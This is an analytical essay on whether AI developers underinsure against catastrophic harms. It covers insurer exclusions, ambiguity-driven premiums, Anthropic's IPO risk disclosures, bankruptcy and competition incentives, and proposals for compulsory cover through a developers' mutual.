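This argument is weakest where it moves from individuals to companies. Trout's evidence of underinsurance comes mainly from research on individuals, including the urn game and the comparison of flood and bicycle insurance. For companies, he relies on a 2018 book by Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem, which he cites on how managers make decisions, not how much insurance they buy. His evidence on founders concerns their personalities and attitudes to risk. He gives no figures comparing what companies pay for catastrophe insurance with their expected losses.

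Trout notes that insurance customers often fall into distinct groups, with anxious people buying and overconfident people going without. He cites McClelland's auctions as a sign that this happens with rare disasters too, but writes that whether it applies to companies "remains unclear".

The terrorism insurance bought by 1,808 large American companies is better evidence of what companies do, and their purchases mostly depended on each company's exposure and finances. This doesn't contradict Trout, because the companies bought it six years after an attack that everyone remembered.

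### What insurers offer and exclude

AI developers can draw on several ordinary kinds of liability insurance. Errors-and-omissions policies pay when faulty work costs a client money, general liability policies pay for injuries and damaged property, and some cyber policies might pay if an AI system caused a security failure. Few of these policies mentioned AI in 2025, but insurance brokers expected them to cover most of the harms AI had already caused, such as false statements by chatbots. Courts also tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, but insurers had begun to add clauses that exclude AI.

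Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single claim at far less than the policy's total limit.

Start-ups such as AIUC, Armilla AI and Testudo, and large insurers such as Munich Re, sell policies specifically for AI, but in 2025 these covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for smaller harms, and that insurers were "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against the two companies.

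In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The filing also disclosed that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the cost of insuring its directors and officers was rising, and that it had promised to cover some of other parties' losses without limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that a catastrophe might also be beyond insurers' expertise.

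The warning about insurers' capacity is plausible. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, nearly 15 times that capital.

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the filing's risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so a long list doesn't show how much the risks affect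 managers' decisions, or whether Anthropic would buy catastrophe insurance at a fair price.

### Why insurers charge more when the odds are unclear

Insurers dislike vague probabilities at least as much as their customers do. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, to set premiums for imaginary risks. Each risk had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the fair premium was $10,000. In some versions, experts disagreed widely about the probability, and in others, $1 million was only the best estimate of the loss. The premiums below leave out the insurer's expenses and profits.

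| What the underwriters knew | Unnamed risk | Earthquake | Leaking chemical tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and loss both known | $15,900 | $19,600 | $17,500 |
| Probability disputed | $24,400 | $23,300 | $27,000 |
| Size of loss uncertain | $17,900 | $23,800 | $24,400 |
| Probability disputed and loss uncertain | $27,000 | $29,400 | $32,300 |

An AI catastrophe belongs in the last row, where underwriters asked for about three times the expected loss.

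The effect can be much larger when many customers would suffer losses together. The researchers also asked actuaries to price 100,000 warranties on a computer part, each paying $100 and each with a 1 in 100 chance of a claim. If the parts failed independently, a disputed probability raised the median premium from $1.05 to $2. If either all the parts or none would fail, it raised the median from $1.22 to about $11. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, and no real policies were at stake.

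AI accidents could resemble the second case. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that most companies rely on models from a few developers, so a fault in one model could harm many of an insurer's customers at once.

Kunreuther and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high premiums. An insurer has to limit its own chance of bankruptcy, and its managers may be more cautious than its shareholders would like, because a failure could ruin their careers. Extra charges can also accumulate. An actuary may add a margin for uncertainty to the recommended price, and an underwriter may then add another without realizing that the price already includes one. Trout suggests that insurers have learned this caution from experience, since the lowest bid for a customer often comes from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk.

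Insurers sometimes refuse to sell at any price. In interviews, reinsurance underwriters said they would probably insure a risk that experts disagreed about, though they might charge more. They tended to refuse when they suspected they were missing an important fact. Both problems apply to AI, because experts disagree about the danger and developers know far more about their systems than insurers do.

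Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost a developer roughly 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. He doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million of cover. A 10% price would be fair if the insurer expected to pay out the full amount once every ten years. A company that put the chance of a full payout at 1 in 100 a year would be paying ten times its expected loss, a worse deal than the dollar bids in McClelland's auctions, so refusing the policy would not show that it was neglecting the risk.

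### Good reasons to go without

A large company might not buy insurance even at a fair price. Its shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they have less reason than a homeowner with one house to pay for protection against one company's losses. Trout himself treats companies as typically indifferent to risk, which means they should refuse to pay more than a fair price unless they want the insurer's advice on safety or their customers require them to be insured.

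Bankruptcy can make insurance worth even less to a company's owners. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, for which it would be liable. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million. They would refuse to pay the fair price of $100 million for full cover, even if they knew the probability exactly.

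A smaller policy would be no better for the owners. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would still owe $80 billion after the disaster and go bankrupt. The policy would help victims, but it would save the owners money only if it covered more than $90 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once the damage exceeds a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to prevent further damage.

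Trout doubts that bankruptcy is the main problem for the leading developers. He calculated in 2025 that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Google or Microsoft but might well bankrupt smaller companies, including Anthropic, though Anthropic might have been able to raise more money. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but by the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026 it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Owners of a company worth that much also have huge future profits to lose.

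He gives more weight to competition. A start-up that is spending its investors' money quickly may be much more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than by causing a disaster. Its managers could take the risk of a disaster seriously and still prefer to spend $50 million on computing power than on insurance. The same pressure can reduce spending on safety. Anthropic warned in its filing that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes.

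Companies may also expect somebody else to bear the cost. A developer has less to insure if it is unclear whether a court would hold it responsible. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argue that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable. The government might also rescue a developer it considers vital to the economy or national security. But an AI disaster could provoke a backlash like the one after Three Mile Island, and Trout notes that the more likely a backlash is, the less a company should count on a rescue.

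As with flood insurance, we can't tell from low purchases which of these reasons applies. A company might buy nothing because it thinks a disaster is impossible, or because it knows the odds but would go bankrupt anyway. Some companies also insure themselves through subsidiaries called "captives". Google and Microsoft own captives, so they may have set money aside even if they buy little from outside insurers.

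A better test would be to offer a company enough cover to protect its owners, at a price below its expected loss. If it still refused, it would probably be neglecting the risk or counting on a rescue. Its own estimates of the risk and its requests for quotes would also be useful evidence. Insurers' reluctance to cover lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that both companies wanted more cover than they could get, but the harms involved were much smaller than a catastrophe.

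### Would compulsory insurance make AI safer?

Trout wants the government to require insurance from the few developers with the most advanced models. Each would need roughly $2 billion or more of cover against specific catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, he would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

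He expects insurers to take rare disasters more seriously than developers do. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. A mutual could also pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too. His model is the American nuclear industry, where operators must belong to an inspection body to buy cover from their mutual.

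Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers are unlikely to make AI much safer, because they failed to make computer systems much safer. In 2012, American officials hoped that cyber insurers would find out which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. But many attacks went unreported, and hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires instead of inspecting customers' systems, so they could learn that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so customers saved little by improving their security. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

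They expect AI to be harder still, since even developers disagree about how to make their systems safe. They also expect insurers to exclude or cap the largest risks, as cyber insurers have done. They would rather have regulators require companies to test their systems and report any harm those systems cause.

Trout replies that even crude pricing can help. If premiums depend on how widely a company deploys its systems, a company that expands recklessly will pay more. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic safeguards, just as cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. He says cyber insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously, and that insurers could test AI models similarly at little cost. He also cites nuclear power, where insurers' estimate of the risk in the 1970s proved much closer than a government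 report's. The insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the report expected one in 20,000 years.

This answers only part of the objection. Suppose one of two equally large developers halves its chance of causing a disaster. If premiums depend on size alone, both still pay the same, so insurance discourages growth but does not reward care. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit by charging enough even if their customers are no safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on this point, concluding that cyber insurers never developed the means to check customers' security well enough to improve it.

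Trout's narrower proposal avoids some of these problems, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few customers could afford to inspect them closely. But that insurer would lose the same $2 billion whether a disaster cost $3 billion or $300 billion, so it would have little financial reason to prevent the larger one in particular. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the worst ones less likely.

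A mutual may also be hard to set up. Kunreuther and colleagues observed that companies are reluctant to join one because each tends to think it is the safest and would pay for the others' mistakes. If AI founders are as overconfident as Trout believes, they will probably be especially reluctant. Nuclear operators formed their mutual only after the accident at Three Mile Island.
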